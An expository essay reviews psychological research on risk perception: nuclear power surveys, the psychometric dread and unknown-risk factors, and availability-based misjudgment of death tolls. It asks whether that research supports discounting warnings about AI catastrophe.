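# Do People Overestimate New and Dreaded Risks? Risk Perception Research and Claims about AI

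## What it means to overestimate a risk

Risk perception is people's judgment of how dangerous something is. Psychologists began to study it closely in the 1970s, when a dispute over nuclear power puzzled them. Most specialists in the technology considered it safe, but much of the public feared it. Opponents had delayed the licensing and construction of new American plants even before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania.

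In *Rating the Risks*, a group of psychologists in Oregon asked members of the League of Women Voters, college students, members of a community service club and a panel of experts to judge the riskiness of 30 activities and technologies. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power first, and the club members ranked it eighth. The experts thought it much less risky than the lay groups did, but they saw more risk than the public in X-rays, which also expose people to radiation. *The perception gap* (Slovic, 2012) reports that surveys in the United States and elsewhere have since consistently found the public more worried than most radiation experts about nuclear power and nuclear waste, and less worried about medical X-rays and natural radon gas.

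Many readers of this research conclude that the public overestimates certain kinds of risk, and some apply this conclusion to artificial intelligence. They argue that people overestimate hazards that are new, dreaded and beyond their control, that a catastrophe caused by advanced AI is such a hazard, and that warnings about it should therefore be given less weight.

"Inflate" and "overestimate" can mean several things, however, and a person can do one of them without doing the others.

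### Hazard, probability and expected deaths

A hazard is an activity, technology or event that can cause harm, such as a river, a car or a reactor. Its probability is the chance that the harm occurs in a given period, usually a year. Its severity is the amount of harm if it occurs. "Risk" is more ambiguous. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) lists five common technical meanings, including the unwanted event itself, the cause of that event, its probability, and its statistical expectation value. Two people who argue over whether a reactor is "a big risk" may therefore mean different things by the word.

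The last of those meanings matters most for comparisons between hazards. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the formula: multiply the probability of an event by its consequence. Where several different accidents could happen, an analyst does this for each and adds up the results:

expected deaths = (p₁ × d₁) + (p₂ × d₂) + …

Each p is the probability of one accident in a year, and each d is the number of people it would kill. The sum is the average yearly death toll over a very long period.

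The dispute over nuclear power is an example. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, a large attempt to calculate the danger from American reactors. According to *Rating the Risks*, the study's analysts concluded that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, and that with 100 reactors running, the odds against such an accident in the next year were about 2,000,000 to 1. Multiplying the deaths by the probability gives 0.00165 expected deaths a year, or roughly one every 600 years. Smaller accidents and later cancers would add to this. By contrast, almost 40 percent of the psychologists' lay respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were disastrous, and more than a quarter expected 100,000 or more.

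A single average leaves out some of what people care about. A hazard that kills ten people every year and a hazard with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 both have ten expected deaths a year. The Delft chapter also gives a broader definition, from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in which a risk is the set of possible scenarios, each with its own probability and consequence. Under that definition the two hazards differ, and someone who minds the second more has not necessarily misjudged either risk.

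### Four measures of overestimation

The simplest measure is a **frequency judgment**, a person's estimate of how often a harm occurs, such as how many Americans die in tornadoes each year. Researchers can compare the estimate with the count in public health records. An estimate above the count is too high, regardless of how the person feels about tornadoes.

A **risk rating** is a score for how risky a hazard is, on a scale that leaves the meaning of "risk" largely open. In *Rating the Risks*, participants gave 10 to the least risky item on the list and scored the rest in proportion, so that a rating of 200 meant "20 times as risky". No official table lists the correct values for such scores, so the psychologists compared them with the best available estimates of annual deaths. The experts' ratings followed the death figures so closely that the experts seemed to treat risk and yearly deaths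 as the same thing. Lay ratings followed them only moderately. The instructions give some support for calling the lay ratings inaccurate, because they referred to fatalities. Deaths from motor vehicles, for instance, were to include those from collisions with bicycles and pedestrians. But lay ratings also rose with how much people dreaded a hazard and how likely they thought a mishap was to be fatal, which suggests that the scores expressed more than an estimate of yearly deaths. A high rating is an error about deaths only if the rater meant it as an estimate of deaths.

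People's choices provide a third measure. A **decision weight** is the influence that a possible outcome has on a choice, and it can differ from the probability the person would state. Suppose someone knows that a loss has a 1 percent chance but will pay as much to avoid it as if the chance were 5 percent. This person judges the probability correctly but gives the loss too much weight. To show this, a researcher has to know what probability the person had in mind and rule out other reasons for paying, above all that a loss twice as large may be more than twice as bad.

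The last is **protective action or demand for regulation**, such as buying insurance, wearing a seat belt, signing a petition, or voting for a ban. Beliefs about probability influence all of these, but so do many other things. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, points out that people choose between courses of action that have risks among their consequences, rather than accepting or rejecting risks in isolation. A driver may, without inconsistency, take a greater risk to pass a slow car and also put off a trip home until well after the bars close. Fischhoff cites a US Environmental Protection Agency review of the health risks Americans face and of existing safety standards, which could find no fixed level of risk that was acceptable in every case. The agency's considerations included whether people took on the risk voluntarily, whether anyone compensated them for it, and what the alternatives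 were. Fischhoff thought this entirely proper, and wrote that identical demands on very different technologies would have been an indictment of the regulators.

Comparing death rates cannot by itself show that people want too much regulation. Fischhoff contrasts a middle-aged worker, who lives by the factory gate because the housing is cheap and the commute is short, with a child whose parents could not afford to move when the factory arrived. Both may be equally likely to die from its emissions. A citizen who wants stricter protection for the child may still have estimated both risks correctly.

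People's attitudes toward a precaution can also change while the facts stay the same. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) discusses American drivers' reluctance to wear seat belts. A fatal accident happened about once in every 3.5 million trips, so going without a seat belt on any one trip can seem reasonable. Over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, the chance of death is about 1 in 100 and the chance of at least one disabling injury is about 1 in 3. In a pilot study, people asked to consider the lifetime figures looked more favorably on seat belts than people asked to consider one trip at a time, although both sets of figures are correct. The researchers left open whether the change in attitude would last or lead anyone to wear a seat belt.

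### One hazard, four answers

A hypothetical fuel depot stands on the edge of a town. Each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it explodes and kills 1,000 residents, so the expected toll is one death a year. Five people drown in the town's river every year. A woman who lives near the depot owns a $200,000 house that the explosion would destroy. She knows the odds and gives a researcher the following answers.

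| Measure | Her answer | Point of comparison | Is it too high? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency judgment | The depot kills one person a year on average | One expected death a year | No |
| Risk rating | Depot 200, river 20 | Five river deaths for each depot death | Only if "risk" means yearly deaths |
| Decision weight | She pays $600 a year to insure the house against an explosion | Expected loss of $200 a year | Only if the size of the loss does not explain it |
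| Demand for regulation | She wants the town to move the depot, and not to spend the same sum on a river fence | Moving the depot saves one life a year, the fence four | Only if lives saved are all that counts |

She rates the depot ten times as risky as the river, though it kills a fifth as many people. If her ratings were estimates of deaths, the comparison would be wrong by a factor of 50. But she has just given the correct number of deaths, so she evidently means something else by the ratings, perhaps that the depot could kill a thousand people in one night and that nobody asked her about it.

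The insurance purchase is harder to interpret. If each dollar mattered equally to her, paying $600 would imply a decision weight of 3 in 1,000 on an event whose probability she correctly puts at 1 in 1,000. But losing her home might well be more than a thousand times as bad for her as losing $200, so the premium could be a sensible purchase without any overweighting. A researcher would need to see more of her choices to tell whether she is overweighting the risk.

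As for the petition, an official who adds up lives would build the fence. Fischhoff's proposal accepts a technology only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society, so a resident who bears the danger and gains nothing from the depot could cite it to object. The official and the resident disagree about ethics, so better statistics would not settle their disagreement.

Her neighbor works at the depot and believes that it kills 50 people a year, a frequency judgment 50 times too high. Yet he rates its risk as low because he trusts his colleagues. He carries no insurance, and he opposes the move because he would lose his job. A researcher surveying petitions would class him as complacent.

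### Heuristics and biases

Psychologists explain many errors in frequency judgments by people's use of heuristics, mental rules that turn a hard question into an easier one. Hardly anyone has accident statistics at hand, so people rely on what they remember hearing or seeing. With the availability heuristic, a person judges how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Slovic and colleagues stress that such rules are often appropriate, because frequent events are usually easier to recall than rare ones. A bias is a systematic error, which pushes answers in a consistent direction instead of scattering them randomly around the right value. Heuristics can produce biases, but evidence that somebody used a heuristic does not show that the answer was wrong. To show a bias in a frequency judgment, a researcher ordinarily needs the right answer to compare it with.

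### The benchmark problem

We know the true figures for the invented town, but real hazards vary greatly in how well their death tolls are known. *Rating the Risks* gives death estimates for only 25 of its 30 items. The estimates for commercial aviation and handguns were counts of known victims, while those for nuclear and fossil-fuel power plants were uncertain inferences about processes that nobody fully understood. No estimate could be found for food coloring.

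This problem is worst for new technologies, especially when dangerous accidents are rare. Suppose 100 reactors run for 20 years, or 2,000 reactor-years, without a serious accident. By a standard statistical calculation, that record rules out, with 95 percent confidence, an accident rate above about 1 in 670 per reactor-year. But the record is too short to distinguish a rate of 1 in 10,000 from a rate of 1 in a billion. Slovic and colleagues note that analysts have to estimate rates in that range from mathematical models and their own judgment. They quote John Holdren, a critic of nuclear power, who thought that no theoretical argument could support numbers so small. He argued that reactors are so complex that the chance of a serious mistake in the safety analysis is large enough to "render meaningless the tiny computed probability of accident".

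In 1978, an official review of the Reactor Safety Study gave him some support. The reviewers acknowledged that the study had made great advances, but they were certain that its margins of error were too narrow and could not say by how much. The estimate that made the public look so mistaken was therefore itself in doubt.

Even a doubtful benchmark can rule out some claims. If the study's worst accident were a thousand times more likely than its analysts calculated, the expected toll from that accident would still be under two deaths a year, while about 50,000 Americans died on the roads each year. To conclude that reactors were as dangerous as cars, a person would have to reject the study's estimate of the accident's death toll as well as its probability. Many opponents rejected both, expecting a serious accident within their lifetimes that would kill hundreds of thousands or even millions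 of people. Counting past victims could not settle whether they were right.

Researchers can find faults in people's judgments without knowing the truth by looking for inconsistency. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged how deadly influenza is. One group, asked directly for the death rate, gave an average answer of 393 deaths per 100,000 cases. Another group was told that 80 million people catch influenza in a normal year and estimated how many of them die. Their average answer was 4,800, or 6 per 100,000. The two averages differ by a factor of more than 60, so they cannot both be right. This kind of test shows that the judgments are unreliable, but not whether people fear influenza too much or too little.

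Slovic and colleagues declined to say whether the public or experts had the more accurate picture of nuclear power's risks. They wrote that vivid images of disaster could exaggerate the public's fears, and that experts, who also rely on what comes easily to mind, could miss ways a reactor might fail. They did not expect new evidence to resolve the disagreement quickly. Some people took the Three Mile Island accident as proof that a catastrophic meltdown could happen, while others took it as proof that the safety systems worked.

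## Dread and unknown risk in the psychometric paradigm

The Oregon psychologists were partly responding to the engineer Chauncey Starr, who had asked in 1969 how much danger a society will accept in return for the benefits of a technology. He used national accident records and economic figures, rather than surveys, as evidence of how much danger Americans had been willing to accept. Economists call this approach revealed preference, because it infers what people want from what they do.

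### Starr's accident records

Starr plotted the death rates of several activities against estimates of their benefits in dollars. He separated voluntary activities, whose risks people choose, from involuntary ones, whose risks society imposes. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote the patterns he reported. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Acceptable risk seemed to rise with about the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. Starr also suggested that people use the death rate from disease as a yardstick for other risks.

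Starr attached caveats to these results, but Otway and Cohen complained that others were citing the results as if they were laws of human behavior. They refitted the curves to his data. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the 1.8th power of benefit instead of the third. The involuntary curve rested on only four points (motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards). Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so that point's position was arbitrary. Without it, involuntary risk rose with the sixth power of benefit. The two new curves also crossed, so the gap between voluntary and involuntary risks depends on the size of the benefit and disappears where the curves meet. Otway and Cohen called any numerical ratio based on these data speculative.

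The benefit figures were no more reliable. Starr valued electric power at about $1,000 per person a year. Otway and Cohen got about $100 from the utility industry's output, and they did not claim that either number was right. They did accept that personal control and the chance to avoid a danger play an important part in which risks people will tolerate.

Even a reliable ratio of 1,000 would not show that people overestimate involuntary risks, because accident records contain actual death rates but not people's estimates of them.

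### The 1978 questionnaire

In a 1978 study, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues directly asked 76 people, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses, to judge the same 30 activities and technologies that appear in *Rating the Risks*. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study almost exactly and describe the procedure in detail in *What makes risk acceptable?*

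Participants first judged either each item's total benefits to society or its total risks. They gave the lowest of the 30 items a 10 and scored the others in proportion, as in *Rating the Risks*. Those judging risks were told to consider the chance of dying and ignore the benefits. The instructions compared the task to voting on laws about nuclear power, handguns or highway safety, where nobody has all the relevant information.

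Next, everyone decided whether each item's current risk was acceptable, too high, or lower than it needed to be. People who found a risk too high stated how many times safer the item would have to be. Dividing the risk rating by this adjustment factor gives an acceptable level of risk. In the 2013 data, for example, motor vehicles had a risk rating of 50 and an adjustment factor of 7.9, so their acceptable level was 50 ÷ 7.9, or about 6.3.

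Finally, participants rated every item from 1 to 7 on nine scales:

- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed understand the risk
- how well scientists understand it
- whether skill or care can prevent harm
- whether the risk is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it "on the level of a gut reaction"
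- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

In the psychometric paradigm, researchers ask people to rate many hazards on many scales, then look for a few dimensions that underlie the ratings. Hundreds of studies have used its concepts, on subjects from bird flu to financial decisions, and researchers have applied the method in Norway, Hungary and Korea.

The 1978 participants thought that half of the risks should be lower and that 40 percent were about right. Their risk ratings had little to do with their benefit ratings. Acceptable risk did rise with benefit, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.31 in the two groups, so there was some support for Starr's general idea that people tolerate more danger for a greater reward. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.)

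In the study that founded this line of research, only dread and the likelihood of death correlated significantly with the risk ratings. The correlation was 0.64 for dread, 0.08 for voluntariness and 0.05 for newness, so people did not rate new hazards as noticeably riskier than old ones.

### From nine scales to two factors

Many of the nine scales overlap. For example, hazards that seem poorly understood by the people exposed to them also tend to seem new and poorly understood by science. Factor analysis summarizes such overlaps. A school might find that marks in algebra, geometry and physics rise and fall together, and that marks in French, Spanish and German do too. Two numbers for each pupil, one for mathematics and one for languages, would then contain most of the information in the six marks.

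The calculation starts from the average rating of each hazard on each scale. Fischhoff and colleagues used a version called principal components analysis, in which the first factor is the weighted sum of the nine scales that varies most from hazard to hazard. The second factor is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and further factors can be found in the same way. Each scale's loading on a factor is the correlation between the two.

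A factor's loadings show how much of the variation in the scales it captures. In the 2013 data, the first factor's nine loadings included 0.98 for risks unknown to those exposed, 0.85 for risks unknown to science and 0.83 for delayed harm. The squares of all nine add up to 4.23. Each scale contributes one unit of variance, so the first factor accounts for 4.23 ÷ 9, or 47 percent, of the total. The second accounts for another 37 percent. Together they capture 84 percent of the variation in the nine scales, which is different from the share of variation in people's risk ratings that they explain.

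Researchers name each factor by looking at which scales load heavily on it, and the result depends on which hazards and scales they include. In 1978 the first factor covered nearly everything, including involuntary, unknown, new and uncontrollable risks as well as dreaded and catastrophic ones. The second consisted mainly of fatal consequences, with smaller contributions from dread and catastrophe. Fischhoff and colleagues called these factors "Technological Risk" and "Severity". The more familiar names, and a somewhat different grouping, came from the Oregon group's later studies.

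### Slovic's map of hazards

The best-known version is in Slovic's *Perception of risk* (*Science*, 1987), which covers 81 hazards and 18 characteristics and places each hazard on a two-axis map.

The horizontal axis is dread risk. Hazards score high on it if people see them as uncontrollable, dreaded, catastrophic, fatal, and unfair in how they distribute risks and benefits. The vertical axis is unknown risk, and hazards at the top seem unobservable, new, delayed in their effects, and unfamiliar to science and to the people exposed. Nuclear power scores very high on dread and is in the upper half for unknown risk. DNA technology, the alteration of organisms' genes, is near the very top for unknown risk but much less extreme on dread. Bicycles are in the opposite corner from nuclear power because their dangers are well known and they injure riders one at a time.

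The higher a hazard scored on the dread axis, the higher people rated its risk, the more they wanted that risk reduced, and the stricter the regulation they wanted. Scores on the unknown axis were much less closely related to risk ratings. Slovic also used the map to explain why some minor accidents cause far more alarm than their death tolls would suggest.

Nuclear power is a poor case for separating the effect of dread from the effect of newness, because people saw it as both dreaded and new. In *Rating the Risks*, it scored at or near the unfavorable extreme on all nine scales, while people saw X-rays as more voluntary, more familiar, less dreaded and less likely to kill.

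### Repeating the study in 2013

In August 2013 Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 83 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and kept the 75 who had clearly read the instructions. The participants were more varied than the League members, but the sample was small. Only 33 people rated risks, and the rest rated benefits.

The order of the hazards had changed little in 35 years. The rank correlation, which compares the order of two lists and ignores the sizes of the scores, was 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit. The nine scales again produced two factors, and the dread factor's share of the variation rose from 21 to 37 percent. This factor now included lack of control and involuntary exposure, as in Slovic's later work. Fox-Glassman and Weber acknowledge that the two samples are too small for a proper statistical comparison of the factors.

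Their average ratings of four hazards show that the less familiar hazards were not always the more dreaded. On the 7-point scales below, a higher number means the hazard is older, less understood, more catastrophic or more dreaded, depending on the scale.

| Hazard | New to old | Unknown to those exposed | Catastrophic | Dreaded | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns | 5.74 | 1.78 | 4.04 | 4.36 | 77 |
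| Nuclear power | 3.73 | 3.59 | 5.97 | 5.28 | 64 |
| Bicycles | 6.42 | 2.22 | 2.33 | 1.61 | 20 |
| Food coloring | 4.07 | 5.04 | 2.56 | 2.06 | 17 |

Handguns are old and well understood, and they had the highest risk rating of all 30 items. Food coloring was among the newest items and seemed the least understood by the people exposed to it, yet it shared the lowest risk rating with contraceptives and food preservatives. Nuclear power had moved from an extreme position on the unknown factor in 1978 to tenth place out of 30, but it still had the second-highest risk rating.

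Some of the 1978 results did not replicate in 2013. In the original study, the riskier people thought an item was, the more they wanted its risk reduced, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.66 in the two groups. In 2013 the correlations were 0.25 and 0.19, neither statistically significant. Respondents rated handguns the riskiest item but, on average, considered their current level of risk acceptable. The link between acceptable risk and benefit also disappeared. This may be partly because many of the hazards had become safer and the share of risks that people wanted lowered had fallen from half to about a quarter.

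These failures should be interpreted with some caution because a few of the answers are very odd. On average, people wanted skiing to be 7 to 12 times safer but were nearly content with the risks of smoking. Participants in pilot tests had already found this part of the questionnaire taxing. Still, the 2013 results do not support the idea that people automatically demand action on risks they rate as high.

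### Why the evidence on novelty is weak

In the 2013 averages, old hazards got slightly higher risk ratings than new ones. The correlation between a hazard's age and its risk rating, calculated from the published table, is about 0.28, which is too weak to rule out chance with 30 hazards. The correlation between dread and risk rating, calculated the same way, is about 0.66, almost the same as in 1978. Of the seven hazards that people considered newest, nuclear power had a risk rating of 64 and the other six had ratings between 17 and 31. Smoking, fire fighting and police work, all old hazards, had ratings above 50.

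One of Fox-Glassman and Weber's analyses seems to contradict this. They used multiple regression, which estimates the effect of each scale while holding the other eight constant, and found that each step toward "new" added 14.4 points to a hazard's risk rating. But hazards also seemed riskier when they were more controllable and better understood by those exposed, the reverse of what the usual account of fear predicts. The scales overlap so much that a regression on 30 hazards has few cases for separating their effects. When Fox-Glassman and Weber replaced the nine scales with the two factors, greater dread went with higher risk ratings and greater unfamiliarity went with lower ones, by about the same amount.

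*Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits* (Gregory and Mendelsohn, 1993) found a similar pattern in a larger set of hazards. It reanalyzed ratings that Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein had collected from 175 people in 1978 and 1979, using 84 of the original 90 hazards and leaving out items such as war and terrorism. On its own, newness was associated with more dread and, less strongly, with higher risk ratings. It had no significant effect on either once the analysis controlled for other traits, including delayed effects, threats to future generations and expected deaths.

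Novelty may still have an influence. People may worry about a new technology because they suspect it will harm future generations, and a regression that controls for this suspicion would hide the influence. But these data give little support to the simple claim that people see more risk in something because it is new, while the evidence for dread is much stronger.

### Death estimates and risk ratings

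The studies of dread do not show that people overestimate the probability of dreaded events. The most direct evidence against that reading comes from the Oregon group, which asked people to estimate deaths as well as rate risks. Slovic reported that lay people, when asked, can give estimates of yearly deaths that are somewhat like the technical estimates. Their risk ratings also reflected other qualities of the hazard, especially its potential for catastrophe and its threat to future generations.

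*Facts vs. Fears* reports that, of all 30 hazards, League members and students gave nuclear power both the lowest estimate of deaths in an average year and the highest risk rating. If dread had simply inflated these death estimates, nuclear power should have been near the top of both lists.

The same people expected enormous losses in a bad year. The psychologists had asked them how many times more deaths a disastrous year would bring than an average one. *Rating the Risks* concludes that this potential for disaster explains much or all of the gap between nuclear power's risk rating and its estimated deaths. It explains less about most other hazards, where disasters play only a small role. Four things almost perfectly predicted the ratings of the League members and students: dread, the likelihood that a mishap would be fatal, and their estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years. The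 experts' ratings were unrelated to any of the nine scales.

The disaster estimates are the best evidence in this research that people held exaggerated beliefs about nuclear power. But they measure how severe people expected a disaster to be, not how likely, because the question told people to assume a disastrous year. Someone who expected 100,000 deaths in such a year would have given the same multiplier whether they thought its chance was one in a million or one in fifty.

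Gregory and Mendelsohn found a similar separation across their 84 hazards. People's estimates of yearly deaths had a strong effect on their risk ratings, second only to a hazard's perceived threat to future generations, but almost no effect on dread. Gregory and Mendelsohn infer that making a technology statistically safer may do little to reduce the dread it arouses. They also found lower risk ratings for things that gave people pleasure or economic benefits, and thought this suggested that some respondents were weighing benefits against danger instead of rating danger alone. This last result is less secure because the two studies of 30 hazards found no significant link between risk and benefit.

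The instructions mentioned the risk of dying, so a critic can fault the ratings as poor measures of mortality. But to show that people overestimate a probability, a researcher would have to ask them for one and compare it with a reliable figure, which the psychometric questionnaires did not do.

The correlations also do not establish whether people rate a hazard as risky because they dread it or dread it because they think it dangerous. Dread can be a reasonable response, so it is not a sign that people have overestimated a hazard. Handguns, for example, scored high on dread in 2013, and firearms had killed more than 30,000 Americans in 2011, or 10.4 of every 100,000.

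### Sjöberg's criticisms and the replies

Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, has argued that the psychometric model explains much less than its supporters claim. He criticizes, among other things, the use of averages. Researchers usually average everyone's answers for each hazard before calculating correlations, which cancels out the differences between people.

Averaging answers across people can make dread seem to explain much more of the variation in risk ratings than it does in individual answers. Suppose that each person's dread score for a hazard is a shared value plus a personal deviation, and that their risk rating is the same shared value plus a separate deviation. Suppose also that the deviations are independent and have three times the variance of the shared values. For individual answers, the correlation between dread and risk is then 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 0.25, so dread explains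 about 6 percent of the variance in risk ratings. Averaging over 76 people divides the variance of the deviations by 76, which raises the correlation to 0.96, and dread then seems to explain more than 90 percent of the variance.

Respondents differ a great deal over which hazards are risky and which are dreadful. Fox-Glassman and Weber report agreement of 0.37 for risk ratings and 0.28 for dread, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (everyone ranks the hazards identically). In Sjöberg's analyses of individual answers, the psychometric traits explained only about a fifth of the variance in risk ratings.

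The usual reply is that averages suit the Oregon group's question. The group wanted to know why the public as a whole rates nuclear power as riskier than bicycles, and individual quirks are a distraction from that. The reply is sound, but it limits what the results can support. A pattern in the averages may explain why one hazard ranks above another without explaining why one person is more worried than her neighbor. It therefore may not support the claim that a particular person's warning about a technology is the product of dread. Fox-Glassman and Weber concede that averaging loses detail and probably makes people look more consistent than they are. They defend it as a way to get a broad view of many hazards, and point to other researchers whose models allow for different patterns among individuals.

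Sjöberg also thinks the standard scales leave out important concerns, in particular the feeling that a technology interferes with nature or is morally wrong. People who object to genetically modified food on those grounds may not dread a catastrophe. Defenders can answer that the method allows for new scales, and the Oregon group went from nine to 18. But Sjöberg's point is supported by Gregory and Mendelsohn's analysis, in which the strongest predictor of risk ratings, the threat to future generations, was not among the original nine scales.

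Sjöberg found that newness added little to the explanation of risk ratings, which largely agrees with the correlation of 0.05 in the 1978 data. Newness has stayed in the model mainly because it helps to define the unknown factor, since people who call a hazard new also tend to call it poorly understood.

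## Availability and the judged frequency of causes of death

People's estimates of yearly deaths, unlike their risk ratings, can be checked against official counts. The Oregon psychologists did this in the mid-1970s, and their results became the standard evidence that people overestimate vivid dangers. They used the availability heuristic, then a very new idea, to explain the results.

### The availability heuristic

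The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the term "availability" for judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) gives the example of a person who judges the divorce rate in her town by thinking of divorced acquaintances. She can judge by how easily she could list them, without actually making the list. People are good at sensing this ease. In one experiment, students had seven seconds to estimate how many members of a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, they could name in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the estimates correlated 0.93 with the numbers students actually named.

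Ease of recall is usually a valid clue to frequency, but other factors also affect it and can cause errors. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known demonstration, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place. A typical text contains twice as many words with K in third place as words that begin with K, but words that begin with K are easier to think of. Of the 152 people, 105 judged the first position more common for most of the letters, and the median estimate for every letter was that it appears first twice as often as third.

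People got this wrong, but ease of recall may not be the reason. In the letter count that Tversky and Kahneman used, only eight consonants are more common in third place than in first, and they took all five of their letters from those eight. Someone who believed that consonants tend to come at the start of words would have been wrong about all five without recalling any examples. *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* (Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser, 2005) also mentions a 1998 study, which Hertwig co-wrote, that found little evidence for the recall explanation.

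### Comparing 41 causes of death

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) chose 41 causes of death with published yearly statistics, leaving out obscure causes and those whose tolls fluctuated widely from year to year. The causes ranged from smallpox, which had killed nobody in the United States since 1949, to all diseases combined, which killed about 1.7 million Americans a year.

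In the first experiment, 111 University of Oregon students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters judged 106 pairs of causes of death. For each pair, they said which cause was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year, and how many times more likely. The students picked the right cause 71 percent of the time and the League members 77 percent, where guessing would have given 50 percent. Most people were usually right when one cause killed at least twice as many people as the other.

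There were some striking exceptions. Stroke killed 85 percent more Americans than all accidents combined, but only 20 percent of the students and 23 percent of the League members chose stroke. On average, the students thought accidental death was 25 times as common. Most students also thought that tornadoes killed more people than asthma, which in fact killed about 20 times as many. In other cases nearly everyone chose correctly but greatly exaggerated the difference. Road accidents killed 1.4 times as many people as diabetes, and the students' average answer was 356 times. (These averages are geometric means, which prevent a few enormous answers from dominating the result.)

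Other students made the same comparisons between English words and between occupations more accurately, so large numbers were not the only difficulty. The correlation between judged and true ratios was 0.90 for words and 0.81 for occupations, compared with 0.69 for causes of death. Lichtenstein and colleagues thought experience might explain the difference, since people read many words every day but rarely encounter a death.

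### Estimating yearly death tolls

A wrong answer about a pair does not show which of the two causes a person has misjudged. So in another experiment, 74 students estimated how many people each cause killed a year. The researchers told 40 of them that road accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, and told the other 34 that electrocution killed 1,000. Both figures were roughly correct. The students who heard the larger number gave higher average estimates for 34 of the 41 causes, which suggests that the students in both groups had few firm figures in mind.

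Lichtenstein and colleagues found two separate patterns of error. One was compression, in which students overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. Students who knew the road toll estimated that botulism killed 379 people a year, when it killed about 2, and that heart disease killed 25,900, when it killed 738,000. Their estimates changed from too high to too low at about 800 deaths a year.

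The other pattern was that students gave some causes higher estimates than others with a similar death toll. The researchers drew a smooth curve through the average estimates to represent the compression and looked at which causes lay above or below it. Botulism, tornadoes, floods, homicide, motor vehicle accidents, all accidents and cancer were among the furthest above, and the researchers called these causes "sensational". Most of those below, such as asthma, diabetes, stroke and heart disease, seemed to be "undramatic, quiet killers". This pattern was not due to chance, since the causes' distances from the curves correlated at 0.91 between the two groups of students, even though the groups had heard different starting figures.

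Later writers have often misread this second finding. When Lichtenstein and colleagues call a cause overestimated "relative to the regression line", they mean that its estimate is above the curve, but not necessarily above the true death toll. Students who knew the road toll estimated 8,441 homicides a year, when the true figure was about 18,900, so the study does not show that people overestimate the number of murders. The students underestimated deaths from diabetes by much more. Both groups also gave estimates below the true figures for cancer and for all accidents. Of the seven sensational causes, only botulism, tornadoes and floods, all of them rare, had estimates above the actual count.

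### Newspapers as an explanation

Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that news coverage made some deaths easier to remember than others. They counted the deaths reported in their local newspaper, the *Eugene Register-Guard*, on 184 days in 1975. For 19 of the 41 causes, including diabetes, breast cancer and tuberculosis, the paper reported no deaths. It reported 278 homicides and 29 suicides, although suicide was the more common cause of death. Homicide received 5,043 square inches of space and suicide 357.

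Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic published a fuller newspaper analysis in 1979. As quoted in Pachur's *The perception of dramatic risks* (2024), they concluded that newspapers greatly underreported all forms of disease and overreported violent and often catastrophic events, such as tornadoes, fires, drownings and homicides.

The newspaper counts helped predict the students' errors. The more deaths the Eugene paper reported from a cause, the further above the curve that cause tended to lie, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.56 in the two groups. Causes that kill several people at once also tended to lie above the curve. But Lichtenstein and colleagues acknowledged other possible explanations. Young people know few victims of stroke or diabetes and relatively many victims of car crashes, so the students' own experience could have misled them in the same direction as the newspaper coverage. People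 may also underestimate deaths from asthma because most people they know with asthma are alive.

To test whether a warning would reduce the errors, Lichtenstein and colleagues told one group of students how publicity and memorable cases could distort their answers and asked them to resist these influences. The warning made no difference. In a second attempt, students tried to improve answers from the first experiment that they knew were seriously wrong. On average, 54 percent of the students who also read about the supposed sources of error got closer to the truth, compared with 52 percent of those who did not. The researchers concluded that people cannot correct these biases just by knowing about them, but the warnings would also have failed if publicity and memorable cases had not caused the errors.

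### Compression without vividness

Availability could also explain compression. If people recall about as many deaths from measles as from diabetes, their estimates for the two will be too similar. But imperfect knowledge can produce compression too, regardless of which deaths people remember or find dramatic.

Hertwig and colleagues present this argument, which they credit to Gerd Gigerenzer and Klaus Fiedler. It is based on regression toward the mean, which is also why students with the best marks on one exam do somewhat less well, on average, on the next. Suppose that judged and true death tolls have the same mean and the same spread, and that the correlation between them is *r*. For causes whose true toll is a distance *x* from the mean, the average judgment will be *r* × *x* from the mean, which is closer than the true toll unless the correlation is perfect.

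Death tolls vary so widely that it makes sense to measure these distances on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the number by ten. Take 1,000 deaths as the middle and let *r* be 0.5, so that judgments shrink halfway toward 1,000. A cause that kills 10 people is two steps below the middle, so people judge it to be one step below, at 100. A cause that kills 100,000 is two steps above, so people judge it to be one step above, at 10,000. As a formula:

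judged deaths = √(true deaths × 1,000)

The table compares this rule with the average estimates of the students who knew the road toll.

| Cause | True deaths a year | Students' average estimate | Halfway rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 45 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 | 300 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 1,370 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 4,340 |
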